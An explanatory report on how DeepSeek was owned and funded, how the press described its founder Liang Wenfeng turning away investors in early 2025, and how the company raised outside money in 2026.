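# DeepSeek's reported refusal of outside investment in 2025, and its later reversal

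## How DeepSeek was owned and funded before 2025

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. It builds large language models, the software behind chatbots, and lets anyone download them. Liang Wenfeng, who still runs the company, founded it in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem in steps before answering. Within days the company was famous, and investors wanted a stake. In February and March 2025 news organisations, citing unnamed sources, reported that Liang was holding them off, though their accounts differed. In 2026 DeepSeek did sell shares to outside investors, in two very large rounds completed in June and October.

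Liang could afford to put investors off in 2025 because DeepSeek already had someone paying for it.

### The hedge fund behind the lab

Liang grew up in Zhanjiang, in southern China, and finished a master's degree at Zhejiang University in 2010. According to Lazarus (2025), in *How DeepSeek’s millennial cofounder went from lowkey math geek*, he opened his first investment firm, Jacobi, in 2013 and started High-Flyer with several college friends two years later. High-Flyer is a quantitative fund, meaning that it buys and sells based on computer models. Some accounts date it to 2015 and others to 2016, probably because it consists of several companies. Exovera's *DEEPSEEK (深度求索)* (2025), a profile compiled from Chinese-language records, lists two management companies from 2015 and an investment partnership from February 2016. In October 2016, the fund made its first trade using deep learning,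 the technique behind today's language models.

Most of the money in a hedge fund belongs to its clients. The firm's income comes from fees, usually a small yearly percentage of the assets plus a share of any profits. High-Flyer's assets passed 100 billion yuan in 2021, according to *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023), an interview with Liang for the Chinese outlet Waves. At an illustrative fee of 1% a year, that would bring in 1 billion yuan before any share of profits. High-Flyer also sold its funds directly to clients, and Liang told Yu that cutting out the middlemen left more profit from the same assets.

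A good part of this income went into graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models. High-Flyer had about 100 of them in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. It then built Firefly I, a computing cluster with 1,100 GPUs, for about 200 million yuan. Two years later it built Firefly II, with about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, for 1 billion yuan. One of Liang's business partners later told the Financial Times, "We didn't take him seriously," a remark quoted in *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup* (Ma, 2025).

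Liang began buying GPUs in bulk in 2021, before the United States restricted exports of such chips to China. By 2023, people in the industry commonly considered 10,000 A100s the minimum for training a large model from scratch. Yu cites a Chinese business publication that counted no more than five companies in China with that many GPUs. Liang said annual electricity and maintenance came to only about 1% of the hardware cost. A new lab would normally raise money from investors to buy this equipment, but Liang already had it running.

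High-Flyer announced its move into large models in April 2023 and named the new organisation DeepSeek in May. The Hangzhou company dates from 17 July. Some of its first staff were on loan from High-Flyer, and the rest were mostly recent graduates of Chinese universities. Exovera counts 139 research and development employees by January 2025. Ma, again drawing on the Financial Times, says DeepSeek paid salaries comparable to those at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

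High-Flyer's portfolio had meanwhile shrunk from more than $13.79 billion at the end of 2021 to a reported $8 billion by January 2025, after regulators cracked down on quantitative trading, according to Lazarus. Gülen (2025) writes in *Why DeepSeek's CEO is turning down millions in funding*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, that several flagship funds had underperformed since 2022. Percentage fees fall as assets shrink, so High-Flyer probably had less money to spare by January 2025 than when it bought the chips.

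### What a founder gives up by selling shares

A company that needs money can borrow it or sell shares, which are portions of its ownership, also called equity. A company selling shares to raise money usually creates new ones, which leaves existing shareholders with a smaller fraction of the company, an effect called dilution.

If a founder holds 72 of a company's 90 shares, the founder owns 80% of it. If an investor then pays $10 million for 10 new shares, at an agreed price of $1 million each, the company has 100 shares and a post-money valuation, which includes the new cash, of $100 million. The investor owns 10% of the company, which is the $10 million divided by that valuation. The founder still has 72 shares, but they now make up 72% of the company.

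How much that hurts a founder depends on the rights that come with the shares. Ordinary shares carry votes. Large investors often also ask for a board seat or a veto over big decisions, so a founder with 72% of the votes may still need their consent. Venture capital funds add a softer kind of pressure. They invest other people's money in young companies and have to return it after some years, so they need an "exit", typically a sale of the company or a stock-market listing. An exit is harder to arrange for a lab that gives its models away and has no product plans.

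DeepSeek's own register later supplied an example of dilution with no outsider involved. In April 2026, according to Liu, in *DeepSeek Founder Injects Own Funds to Lift Chinese AI Firm’s Registered Capital*, Liang put in 5 million yuan and raised the registered capital from 10 million to 15 million. His direct stake rose from 1% to 34%. The other registered holder dropped from 99% to 66% without selling anything. (Nobody should read a valuation into those sums. Registered capital is a nominal figure, and DeepSeek was by then reportedly seeking investors at more than $10 billion.)

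### The 84% and the 99%

Reports on DeepSeek's ownership before 2026 attribute either about 84% to Liang or about 99% to High-Flyer or an affiliate. Both figures come from the same register but measure different things. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of Chinese AI companies by a corporate-records firm, separates direct registered ownership from "look-through" interest, which is found by tracing each shareholder back to the people behind it. Voting control is a third measure.

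The 99% is registered ownership. Exovera's profile sets out the chain as it stood in January 2025:

| Company | Holder | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (Hangzhou) | Ningbo Cheng'en, a limited partnership | 99% |
| DeepSeek (Hangzhou) | Liang Wenfeng | 1% |
| Ningbo Cheng'en | Liang Wenfeng | 50.1% |
| Ningbo Cheng'en | Ningbo Chengxin, a limited partnership | 49.8% |
| Ningbo Cheng'en | Ningbo Chengpu, a company | 0.1% |

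Exovera also gives a figure of 68.21% for both Chengxin and Chengpu. If that is Liang's interest in each, his share of Cheng'en would be 50.1% plus 68.21% of the remaining 49.9%, or about 84.1%. Ninety-nine percent of that, plus the 1% he holds directly, would give him 84.3% of DeepSeek.

Exovera gives almost the same figure, 84.29%, but in a table of the High-Flyer group's holdings. That label looks like a mistake, because the total only reaches that figure if it includes the stakes Liang holds in his own name. Barboza (2025), in *The Essential Database of Chinese Companies*, also uses corporate filings, puts Liang's stake at 84% of DeepSeek and 85% of High-Flyer, and finds that private rather than state capital built the company. Liang's partners in Chengxin, including Zheng Dawei, Li Huan and Chen Zhe, hold the remaining 16% or so of DeepSeek. Zheng and Chen are High-Flyer executives.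 Liu still gives 84.3% for April 2026, after Liang's cash injection, although the same calculation on the new register would give about 89.5% if nothing else had changed.

Sources differ on whether High-Flyer owns DeepSeek. Fortune (2026) says that the hedge fund Zhejiang High-Flyer Asset Management does. Nover, writing for GZERO Media, says more cautiously that Liang effectively controls DeepSeek through the fund, which spun the lab off as an independent company in 2023. The ownership chain in Exovera's profile includes no High-Flyer fund company. Cheng'en is a separate partnership with many of the same people behind it, so DeepSeek and High-Flyer look like sister companies under one dominant owner. This isn't quite certain, because Exovera's list of Chengxin's partners ends with "and others".

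The records do not show how High-Flyer's money reached DeepSeek. DeepSeek's paid-in capital was 10 million yuan. Yu estimated in 2023 that a single training run cost about that much and that getting started took 50 million. The rest must have come another way, perhaps as loans or free use of the Firefly machines.

### What Liang told Waves

Almost everything Liang has said publicly about funding in these years comes from two interviews with Waves, in May 2023 and July 2024. Fidelity's January 2025 news report *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* calls the interviews rare and says he otherwise stayed mostly out of the public eye.

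In the first interview he was open to outside money. Asked who would pay for the research, he said, "High-Flyer, as one of our funders, has an adequate R&D budget," and added that the fund gave hundreds of millions of yuan a year to charity and could redirect some of it if necessary. When Yu pressed him on how he could keep up in a contest that cost $300 million to enter, he answered, "We are also looking for different funders to talk to." The talks had not gone well. He said many venture capitalists had doubts about research because they needed an exit and wanted products on the market quickly, so "it's hard to get financing from VCs" for a lab that put research first.

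He acknowledged that the investors had understood him correctly. He said DeepSeek would do "just research and exploration", with no applications, and he doubted that anyone could find a commercial reason for it, since basic research earns a poor return. He said OpenAI's early backers had invested without thinking about returns, and he seems to have had similar investors in mind.

According to Gülen's summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, Liang approached various venture firms, some international, and had trouble raising money mainly because they saw no clear plan for revenue. This account is second-hand and gives no names or dates, but it fits what Liang said at the time. As far as anyone has documented, investors' reluctance came before DeepSeek's reported refusal of outside investment.

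By July 2024, Liang's tone had changed. DeepSeek had just set off a price war in China with its V2 model, and Waves mentioned media reports that High-Flyer planned to spin off the lab and list it on the stock market. In ChinaTalk's translation, *Deepseek*, he replied, "We do not have financing plans in the short term." He said, "Money has never been the problem for us", and named the bans on shipments of advanced chips as the real obstacle. When the interviewer suggested that building human-level AI might require alliances and more capital, he said, "More investments do not equal more innovation", arguing that big firms would otherwise have monopolised all innovation already.

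In the same interview, Liang estimated that the best Chinese work needed twice the computing power of the best work abroad because of weaker model design and training methods, and twice as much again because it used data less efficiently, making four times as much for the same result. This explains why chips worried him so much, since money could close the gap only if suppliers were allowed to sell the chips to Chinese companies.

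Liang said only that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money "in the short term". ChinaTalk's introduction drops that qualifier and makes the stronger claim that DeepSeek "has no plans to fundraise". Liang also left open the possibility of making applications, saying that nothing stopped DeepSeek from doing so if it needed to. He did not think that staying out of the funding market hurt hiring. Asked how a lab that neither raised money nor sought publicity could attract talent, he said, in ChinaTalk's version, that the best people want the hardest problems.

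Gülen quotes Liang as telling Chinese media in 2023, "I don't want to share control of my company," but the quotation is suspect. The translated Waves interview from that year contains nothing close to it. An earlier source is unlikely, because Yu described that interview as Liang's first in public in more than a decade in business. Liang may well have wanted to keep control, but in the 2023 interview he objected to investors' haste.

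### January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion, and the Nasdaq index lost 3%. Investors had been counting on AI companies to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres, but this Chinese lab seemed to need far less. The widely repeated figure of $5.576 million came from the technical report on V3, which DeepSeek had released in December 2024. It is the cost of 2.788 million GPU hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and covers only the training run. It excludes earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of chips, which High-Flyer had been helping to pay for.

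By 29 January, DeepSeek's free assistant had overtaken ChatGPT as the top-rated free app in Apple's US store. This popularity was expensive, because every answer uses GPU time and free users pay nothing. A lab with a fixed stock of chips also has to choose between serving users and training its next model. In the early hours of 28 January, DeepSeek temporarily restricted sign-ups from outside China. The company blamed large-scale malicious attacks, so demand alone does not explain the restriction, but the interruptions continued. By March, Gülen writes, the chatbot was often failing under heavy use, and DeepSeek was offering off-peak discounts to reduce the load on its servers.

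High-Flyer's fees had been enough to fund a research lab with few users, but it was not yet clear whether they could also fund a service with millions. On 19 February The Information ran the headline "DeepSeek Weighs Raising Outside Money For First Time". The "first time" is doubtful, because Liang had told Yu in May 2023 that he was already looking for other funders.

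## What the press reported in February and March 2025

The first story about someone buying into DeepSeek appeared twelve days before that headline, and the supposed buyer denied it the same day. Over the next five weeks, the press reported that DeepSeek was considering outside investment, and then that its founder did not want it yet. Nearly all of the coverage relied on unnamed sources.

In February and March 2025, the press reported many approaches to DeepSeek by investors but almost no offers. In an approach, an investor tells a company it would like to invest, whereas an offer has terms, such as a price and the size of the stake. Much of the later confusion comes from treating approaches as offers.

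### The Alibaba rumour

On 7 February, reports spread online that Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, would pay $1 billion for 10% of DeepSeek. TechNode noted that this implied a valuation of $10 billion. Pandaily's *Alibaba Denies $1 Billion Investment in DeepSeek* reported further claims that the two companies' teams were already discussing how to carry out the deal, and that Alibaba Cloud would supply most of the computing power for answering users' questions. Neither outlet gave a source for any of these claims.

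Yan Qiao, a vice president at Alibaba, replied on her personal WeChat feed, applauding DeepSeek as a fellow Hangzhou company but calling the investment story "fake news". *Alibaba exec says reports that it plans to invest in DeepSeek are*, a Reuters report by Goh, took the post from the Chinese outlet The Paper. Yan's statement is better evidence than most of what followed because it is the only one in these weeks from a named person on either side of a possible deal. She denied that Alibaba planned to invest, but did not say that Alibaba had asked for a stake and that Liang had refused.

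Pandaily also printed a denial from what it called "an artificial intelligence assistant for DeepSeek". This looks like the chatbot's answer to a question about the rumour, and it is worthless as evidence because a chatbot has no information about its maker's negotiations. Two weeks later, Caixin's *DeepSeek Becomes Subject and Source of Market Misinformation* (2025) reported that people were publishing false claims about business deals with DeepSeek, which the chatbot then repeated. It also reported that a twelfth company listed in mainland China had had to clarify that it was not working with DeepSeek.

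Alibaba's American shares rose nearly 7% before the market opened, amid the rumour that it would invest $1 billion in DeepSeek. The rise added about $15 billion to the company's value, bringing it to $238.1 billion by Pandaily's figures. It is unclear how much of the gain the rumour caused, because Pandaily puts the jump before Yan's denial and TechNode puts it after. Alibaba's Hong Kong shares gained another 5.5% the following Monday, after the denial was public. By then there was also news that Alibaba Cloud had just added six more DeepSeek models to its service, as Cao reported in *Alibaba offers more DeepSeek AI models at low prices, denies investment rumours*. Alibaba could do this without owning any of DeepSeek, because anyone could download the models.

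### A company weighing outside money

On 19 February Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu reported in The Information, an American technology news site, that DeepSeek's sudden fame had created a "dilemma" about whether to raise money. They wrote that the company had avoided doing so until then, partly because investors might press it to turn its research into products too quickly.

Reuters' *DeepSeek's outside funding draws interest from Alibaba, Chinese state funds* (2025) summarised the rest of the story, which relied on people with knowledge of internal discussions. DeepSeek was reportedly considering outside funding because it needed more chips and servers to serve its users and develop new models. Executives at DeepSeek and High-Flyer were also discussing whether to turn the research lab into a business with revenue and, eventually, profit.

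According to the same report, Alibaba was interested in investing, and two state-linked investors had contacted DeepSeek: China Investment Corporation, the country's sovereign wealth fund, and the National Social Security Fund, a reserve for future pensions. PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Considers Raising Outside Funding Amid Demand for AI Chatbot* (2025), citing The Information's story, adds that many large investors and state-affiliated funds had been in touch with DeepSeek in the preceding weeks. It also mentions a worry inside DeepSeek that money from major Chinese investors could limit its business in the United States. It was unclear what the company would decide.

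None of these accounts gives a price, a stake or a reply from Liang to any particular investor. *Alibaba, Chinese state funds interested in investing in DeepSeek, The Information reports* (Varghese, 2025), the first Reuters news flash, was one sentence long and reported only that Alibaba and the funds had "expressed interest in investing". The Information was describing a company that might be about to take outside money for the first time, so citing its story as evidence that DeepSeek refused investors misreads it.

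The claim about Alibaba and Yan's denial twelve days earlier are in tension, but both could be true. She had denied that Alibaba would invest, but the company could still have asked whether DeepSeek was open to investment. Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek answered Reuters' requests for comment, and Reuters could not immediately reach the two funds.

The next day, Securities Times, a Chinese financial newspaper, reported that an anonymous insider at DeepSeek had called the report just a "rumor", according to Xu (2025), in *DeepSeek Source Denies Chinese AI Startup Is Mulling Outside Funding, Report Says*. The Information's sources were also anonymous. The insider's remark does not make clear what was wrong with the report. It could mean that no one at DeepSeek had discussed raising money, or only that the company had no plan to do so. The second meaning would be compatible with most of what Osawa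 and Liu had written. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Denied Reports of Seeking External Funding* presented the unnamed insider's remark as a statement by DeepSeek itself.

### From considering to putting off

The first report that DeepSeek was turning investors away came about a week later, in the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025), which a Malaysian newspaper reprinted on 1 March. In it, an unnamed source close to the company said DeepSeek was in no rush to conduct "further fundraising" or start new commercial activities. The word "further" is odd, since DeepSeek had no known outside shareholders. The article also described DeepSeek as "turning away visitors and potential investors knocking at its door", but cited no source for this and named no investor.

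Alibaba, one of the companies reported to be interested in DeepSeek, owns the South China Morning Post, which disclosed its ownership in Cao's article. There is no sign that this affected the story. The source said "only time can tell" whether Liang's choice was wise, because better algorithms alone would struggle to keep DeepSeek ahead of rivals with more computing power.

The best-known account, a longer report in the Wall Street Journal, followed online on Monday 10 March and in print the next day. In *Investors Want a Piece of DeepSeek. Its Founder Says Not Now*, Feng and Huang (2025) wrote that Liang had rejected proposals to make quick money from his programs and had told prospective investors that he wanted to keep the spirit of a science project. People familiar with the matter said he had told associates that he "isn't in a hurry" to take investment because he feared outsiders would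 interfere in the company's decisions. He was also "cautious" about government-linked investors.

In this account, Liang flatly rejected making quick money from the models. He was postponing a decision on outside shareholders, and the caution towards state-linked investors was even further from a refusal. The Standard's *DeepSeek founder in no rush to make money*, a Hong Kong summary of the Journal's story, blurs these distinctions by saying he turned down the proposals to make money because he feared outside influence. Feng and Huang give that fear as the reason he was in no hurry to get investment.

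Feng and Huang also reported, citing people familiar with the companies, that executives from Chinese technology companies, including Alibaba and WeChat's owner, Tencent, had met Liang in the preceding weeks to discuss "potential cooperation". The only disagreement the sources described was over Liang's unwillingness to charge for DeepSeek's core models. Cooperation could have meant renting servers to DeepSeek or building its models into other products, among other things, and both Alibaba and Tencent already offered the models through their cloud services. The Journal's account does not describe an offer from either company to buy shares.

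One reported offer was a low-interest loan from the state-owned Bank of China, according to people familiar with the discussions. Liang could have accepted it without taking on any outside shareholders. No report appears to say whether he did. The loan therefore should not be counted among the investments that DeepSeek refused.

On Thursday 13 March, the Financial Times published the broadest description of a refusal. According to Techzine's *DeepSeek prioritizes research over revenue*, which summarises that report, Liang was not responding to interest in investing from large Chinese technology companies, venture capital firms or sovereign wealth funds. Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek 'clearly not interested' in scaling up* goes further, describing him as "outright declining" investment from "venture and state-backed funds", though it presents only the second phrase as a quotation from the Financial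 Times. Not responding to investors' interest does not necessarily mean that Liang had received an offer.

The Financial Times also quoted someone as saying, "They clearly are not interested in scaling up right now." Tom's Hardware calls this person an industry insider, while Zuhair, in *DeepSeek Reportedly Rejects Milking The AI “Cash Cow”*, says it was a Chinese investor. An investor would have been in a good position to know whether DeepSeek was taking money, but the quoted remark is about expansion, not about whether DeepSeek had turned this investor down. Zuhair also writes that Liang rejected collaborations with Tencent and ByteDance, which is hard to reconcile with Feng and Huang's report that he had just been discussing cooperation with Tencent.

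Reuters' *DeepSeek to focus on research over revenue in contrast to Silicon Valley* (2025), a short version of the story, reported that DeepSeek had chosen research over revenue and that its sales had met ongoing costs in February. It left out the approaches from investors, so many readers will have missed them.

Techzine says DeepSeek had to suspend sales of access to its models for a time "due to a lack of funds". This is probably an error, perhaps in translation. PYMNTS had attributed the restriction to a shortage of server capacity, and running out of cash would be odd for a company whose revenue had just covered its costs. Techzine also reports that some insiders think DeepSeek might have to accept state funds at some point to win more political support.

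### Who asked, and what Liang answered

The table lists the approaches by investor. "None reported" means the coverage includes no answer from Liang or DeepSeek to that approach.

| Who | What they reportedly wanted | Reported answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 10% of DeepSeek for $1 billion | None reported; Alibaba denied the plan | Unsourced rumour; denial by a named executive |
| Alibaba | To invest, no terms given | None reported | Unnamed sources in The Information |
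| Alibaba and Tencent | "Potential cooperation" | Liang did not want to charge for core models | Unnamed sources in Feng and Huang |
| China Investment Corporation; National Social Security Fund | To invest, no terms given | None reported | Unnamed sources in The Information |
| Bank of China | To lend at low interest | None reported | Unnamed sources in Feng and Huang |
| Unnamed potential investors | To invest | Turned away, or told "not now" | South China Morning Post, without a source; unnamed sources in Feng and Huang |
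| Unnamed technology companies, venture capital firms and sovereign funds | To invest | No response | Unnamed sources in the Financial Times, via Techzine |

These reports describe Liang turning down groups of investors, but none names a specific investor he refused. The only price given for a stake came from the rumour that Alibaba denied.

DeepSeek was probably not looking for investors by March. Three newspapers reported this within about two weeks, and their sources used similar phrases ("no rush", "isn't in a hurry" and "right now"). The same few people could have spoken to more than one paper, so the reports may not be three separate confirmations. The Information's February account does not contradict them, because DeepSeek could have considered raising money and then decided to wait, although none of the newspapers reported such a decision.

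### How interest became rejected offers

Later summaries often filled in the missing names and terms. Nover summarised the Journal's story the same week, with a headline that DeepSeek "says no to outside investment", and wrote that Tencent and Alibaba were "among those that have tried to invest". The claim about Alibaba had some basis, because The Information had reported its interest in February, but for Tencent the Journal had described only a meeting about cooperation. Together, the headline and the sentence imply that DeepSeek rejected investments from both companies.

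The second example is from April 2026, when DeepSeek was in talks to raise money. Quartz (2026), citing a new report by The Information, wrote that DeepSeek had earlier rebuffed "approaches" from venture capital firms and technology companies, but the line under the headline called these "multiple offers from investors".

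## The reasons given, and how the stance held until early 2026

Liang gave no interviews in the weeks after R1 made him famous, so the four reasons the press reported for his stance come from people who knew him or his company. The last, that DeepSeek could fund itself, explains how he could do without outside investment more than why he wanted to.

### Interference and pressure to make products

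Feng and Huang attributed Liang's stance to a fear of interference, and The Information pointed to pressure to commercialise too quickly. These two reasons overlap, because investors were most likely to interfere in the choice between research and products. They are also the best supported, since Liang had complained on the record in 2023 about venture capitalists who wanted a quick exit.

It is less clear how much power an investor could have gained. Liang's interest in DeepSeek was about 84%, so if the company had issued new shares worth 10% of the total, he would still have held about 76%. An outsider would have needed a board seat or a veto to block him, and Liang was in a good position to refuse both. Other founders have negotiated even more control. At Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI startup, the founder's board vote counts for one more than all the others combined, according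 to a January 2026 essay in the newsletter Interconnected. The essay argues that such rules don't remove the pressure, because venture investors eventually expect large-scale sales however the board votes. Liang may have feared that expectation more than losing a vote. No report describes what rights any investor asked for.

DeepSeek already charged businesses, mainly in healthcare and finance, to connect their software to its models. But Liang had no interest in building up those sales quickly, according to the Financial Times' sources. Techzine wrote in its summary of that report that his rivals Alibaba and Tencent were winning over business customers in China with more mature services. About half of Tencent's cloud customers had tested DeepSeek's models, and Apple had chosen Alibaba's model over DeepSeek's for iPhones in China. An investor would probably have pushed Liang to go after these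 customers.

Later evidence supports this. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an August 2026 commentary on leaked minutes of an investor meeting, says Liang admitted that the lab had considered closing its consumer products in 2025 because it put so little effort into them. Few shareholders would have accepted that from a company whose app had topped the charts in January of that year.

### A visible tie to Beijing

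Liang was cautious about state-linked investors, according to Feng and Huang, because he believed a connection to Beijing could make it harder for DeepSeek's models to win users worldwide. Authorities in various countries were restricting DeepSeek over data security, and the United States was considering banning it from government devices. On 11 March The Information reported that European banks were trying out the models, while American banks stayed away because of perceived security risks and tension between Washington and Beijing.

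However, all this happened while DeepSeek had no known state shareholder, and foreign suspicion came before the first report that state funds wanted to invest. On 28 January Yam and Ha (2025) wrote that official connections could explain the company's rapid progress. Their article, *China's DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing*, was published by Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government. They cited Liang's recent meeting with Premier Li Qiang, who had asked experts to comment on his annual report. On 17 February Liang was also among the leading executives who met President Xi Jinping. State television showed him briefly, but the official account did not quote him, as the South China Morning Post noted.

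The state also gave practical help. The Financial Times reported in March that DeepSeek had gained access to state-funded data centres, which Techzine says eased the limits on its computing power. Liang accepted the state's help while hesitating to take its investment, but there were practical differences between the two. A Chinese founder can hardly decline an invitation from Xi, and using a state-funded data centre doesn't give the state a vote in the company. A state fund's stake would have lasted for years and appeared in the company register, where any foreign regulator could find it. Keeping state funds out could stop DeepSeek's reputation abroad from getting worse, but it could not reassure people who distrusted the company just because it was Chinese.

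There is a weaker sign that Liang kept his distance from local officials. Trivium China's *Did DeepSeek turn down a government invite?* (2025) noted that DeepSeek was missing from a technology symposium that the Communist Party secretary of Zhejiang, its home province, held on 13 February. Alibaba Cloud and the robot maker Unitree attended. Trivium guessed that DeepSeek had declined, possibly because provincial officials could do little about its shortage of advanced chips, but had no evidence that the province had invited DeepSeek.

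### Whether DeepSeek could pay its own way

The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that DeepSeek's revenue covered its ongoing costs for the first time in February 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, an industry insider told the newspaper that this was "a rare situation where the founder is wealthy and committed enough" to keep the company lean.

The summaries of the report do not define "ongoing costs", but the phrase probably excludes chip purchases. ChinaTalk cites DeepSeek's own analysis from that month, which put R1's revenue at $562,027 on an average day, with a "profit margin" of 545%. That percentage must compare profit with costs, since profit cannot exceed revenue. Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek’s Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale* gives the costs as $87,000 a day and describes the revenue as theoretical. DeepSeek's actual revenue was presumably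 lower, because its chatbot was free.

Even if DeepSeek had earned the theoretical amount every day, its February revenue would have been less than $16 million. High-Flyer's Firefly II cluster had cost about $138 million. Buying another would have taken almost nine months of revenue at that rate, with nothing left for salaries or electricity.

High-Flyer would have had to pay for most of any expansion, and it had shrunk. A Bloomberg profile that TechCentral republished in January 2025, *Liang Wenfeng built DeepSeek in the shadow of a hedge fund rout*, puts its assets at around 60 billion yuan by then. High-Flyer had apologised to clients in December 2021 after record losses at some of its funds, and stopped accepting new money. Three months later, its head of marketing advised some clients to withdraw. A 1% annual fee on 60 billion yuan would have brought in 600 million yuan, before any share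 of profits. That would not have paid for another Firefly II, even if High-Flyer had no expenses of its own.

Liang's personal wealth is harder to assess. The Bloomberg profile assumed he owned 51% of High-Flyer and valued that stake at $71 million, while Reuters called him a billionaire. Estimates of what he had already spent also vary. Tom's Hardware reports more than $1.6 billion spent on hardware and more than 50,000 Nvidia GPUs without giving a source, but the purchases it attributes to the Financial Times' sources total 20,000 GPUs.

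The evidence suggests that DeepSeek could keep going as a research lab of about 160 people. The evidence that it could also afford the extra chips and servers that had reportedly led it to consider outside money in February is much weaker. Renting capacity was a cheaper way to serve users, and Tom's Hardware reported that DeepSeek would turn to other companies' data centres if demand outgrew its own.

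### Zhejiang's screening of investors

On 14 March 2025 The Information reported that Zhejiang's government had begun screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders in person. It cited two people with knowledge of the situation. Three others said company executives had forbidden some researchers from travelling abroad freely.

Until then, the coverage had presented the refusal as Liang's own decision. If provincial officials were choosing his visitors, they may have turned some investors away without giving him a say. But screening can't explain the whole episode, because Liang had reportedly put off some investors himself, and officials would have had little reason to vet investors if none could ever get through. The province probably limited which investors he could consider but left the decision to him.

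The opening of The Information's story does not give the screening's start date or criteria, or say whether officials turned anyone away. Liang may have resented the screening, or he may have asked for it to keep visitors away. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* suggests that the aim was to prevent leaks and unauthorised acquisitions, but says nobody had confirmed whether the new restrictions came from the company or the authorities. That doubt applies mainly to the travel rules, since The Information had attributed the screening to the provincial government. More than a year later, The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* described a blurred line between company policy and government guidance in such rules.

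NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, went further and wrote that the Chinese government now had a "direct role in deciding who can invest in DeepSeek". An investor who can't get a meeting is unlikely to get shares, but screening visitors is different from approving a sale. No report from March 2025 describes officials blocking a deal that Liang wanted.

### A year without a share sale

DeepSeek is not known to have sold any shares to outsiders during the rest of 2025 or the first three months of 2026. In June 2026, The Information wrote that DeepSeek had relied entirely on Liang's personal wealth until about two months earlier. Meanwhile, other labs were raising huge sums. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, closed a $20 billion round of shares and debt in January 2026.

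DeepSeek's most visible problem in these months was chips. In June 2025 The Information reported that new US export controls had left China short of Nvidia's server chips, which could limit the use of R2, the planned successor to R1. In August it reported that DeepSeek would train some models on Huawei chips after the Chinese government pressed technology companies to use domestic suppliers. The state could evidently influence DeepSeek's decisions without owning any of it. In December, six people told The Information that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, which smugglers had brought into China in breach of US rules.

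Export controls limited the value of outside investment to DeepSeek, because more money would not have let it buy these chips legally. The money could still have paid for Huawei chips and rented servers.

High-Flyer's finances had improved by then. Its funds gained 56.6% on average in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder Liang’s funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026), which used data from the consultancy PaiPaiWang. Interconnected gives a 53% return and a profit of more than $700 million but cites no source for either, so the Bloomberg figure is more reliable.

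The $700 million figure also needs correcting, because Bloomberg's article gives it as an estimate of revenue, not profit. The estimate came from Li Minghong, an investment director at another Chinese fund company, who assumed that High-Flyer charged 1% of assets and 20% of gains. A fund that ended the year with 70 billion yuan after a 56.6% gain would have started with about 44.7 billion and made 25.3 billion. A 20% share of that gain is about 5.1 billion yuan, or roughly $700 million, so the estimate is plausible. But the asset figures are imprecise. The 60 billion yuan reported in January 2025 would have grown to about 94 billion at that rate, whereas Bloomberg says only that High-Flyer managed more than 70 billion, so clients may have withdrawn money.

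Li said Liang now "certainly has more money" for staff and computing power. Interconnected presumes that most of the year's profit went into DeepSeek, but no published account shows how much did.

### Independence as an advantage or a handicap

Interconnected called the absence of investors DeepSeek's "only enduring advantage". It conceded that DeepSeek's models were no longer the most capable, the cheapest or the most open among those anyone could download. But it argued that DeepSeek could give its GPUs to the best ideas, while teams at a company with products to sell compete for GPUs to launch new services, run popular ones or test research ideas. In its view, DeepSeek also benefited from having no soaring valuation to make employees envious of one another's shares.

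The essay also argues that good research may not need the most computing power. It quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who pointed out that AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition system, was built on two GPUs. DeepSeek's own record gives this some support. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Meta used about 11 times as many GPU hours to train a Llama model as DeepSeek used to train V3, even though Meta had better chips and its model performed no better. The paper also notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers.

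Two GPUs may be enough to show that an idea works, but they can't train a leading model or serve millions of people. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical paper DeepSeek published in December, acknowledges that the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power, and says that DeepSeek planned to use more in future. The model also had to write longer answers than Google's Gemini 3 Pro to match their quality, which takes more computing power per question. This is good evidence that DeepSeek was short of resources, since companies rarely exaggerate their own weaknesses, but the paper does not distinguish a lack of money from a lack of chips.

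Liang's reported comments to investors in 2026 are mixed on whether a lack of money was holding DeepSeek back. Momentum Works translated parts of a leaked transcript that he has not confirmed. In it, he says DeepSeek's "level of capital investment" could not support as much high-quality data labelling as American labs could afford. Half of DeepSeek's core researchers were doing this work, which involves preparing examples for a model to learn from. But later in the same session, he says the company's existing capital was enough to expand as fast as possible, and that the real limit was time.

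Independence did not stop rivals from hiring DeepSeek's staff either. Luo Fuli, one of its best-known researchers, left and now leads AI work at the electronics company Xiaomi. But raising outside money doesn't guarantee that a company will keep its staff, as Interconnected points out. Sutskever's startup has raised $3 billion and still lost its first chief executive to Meta.

The investor who wrote the essay would "love" to own part of DeepSeek but predicted that letting in any outsider would ruin it. Three months later, on 17 April 2026, The Information reported that DeepSeek was in talks to raise outside money.

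## The change of course in 2026

In April 2026, DeepSeek was initially seeking at least $300 million at a valuation of at least $10 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Seeks to Raise Money at $10B-Plus Valuation* (2026), a summary of The Information's first story. That would have been about 3% of the company. Two months later, DeepSeek closed its first round, raising more than 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion.

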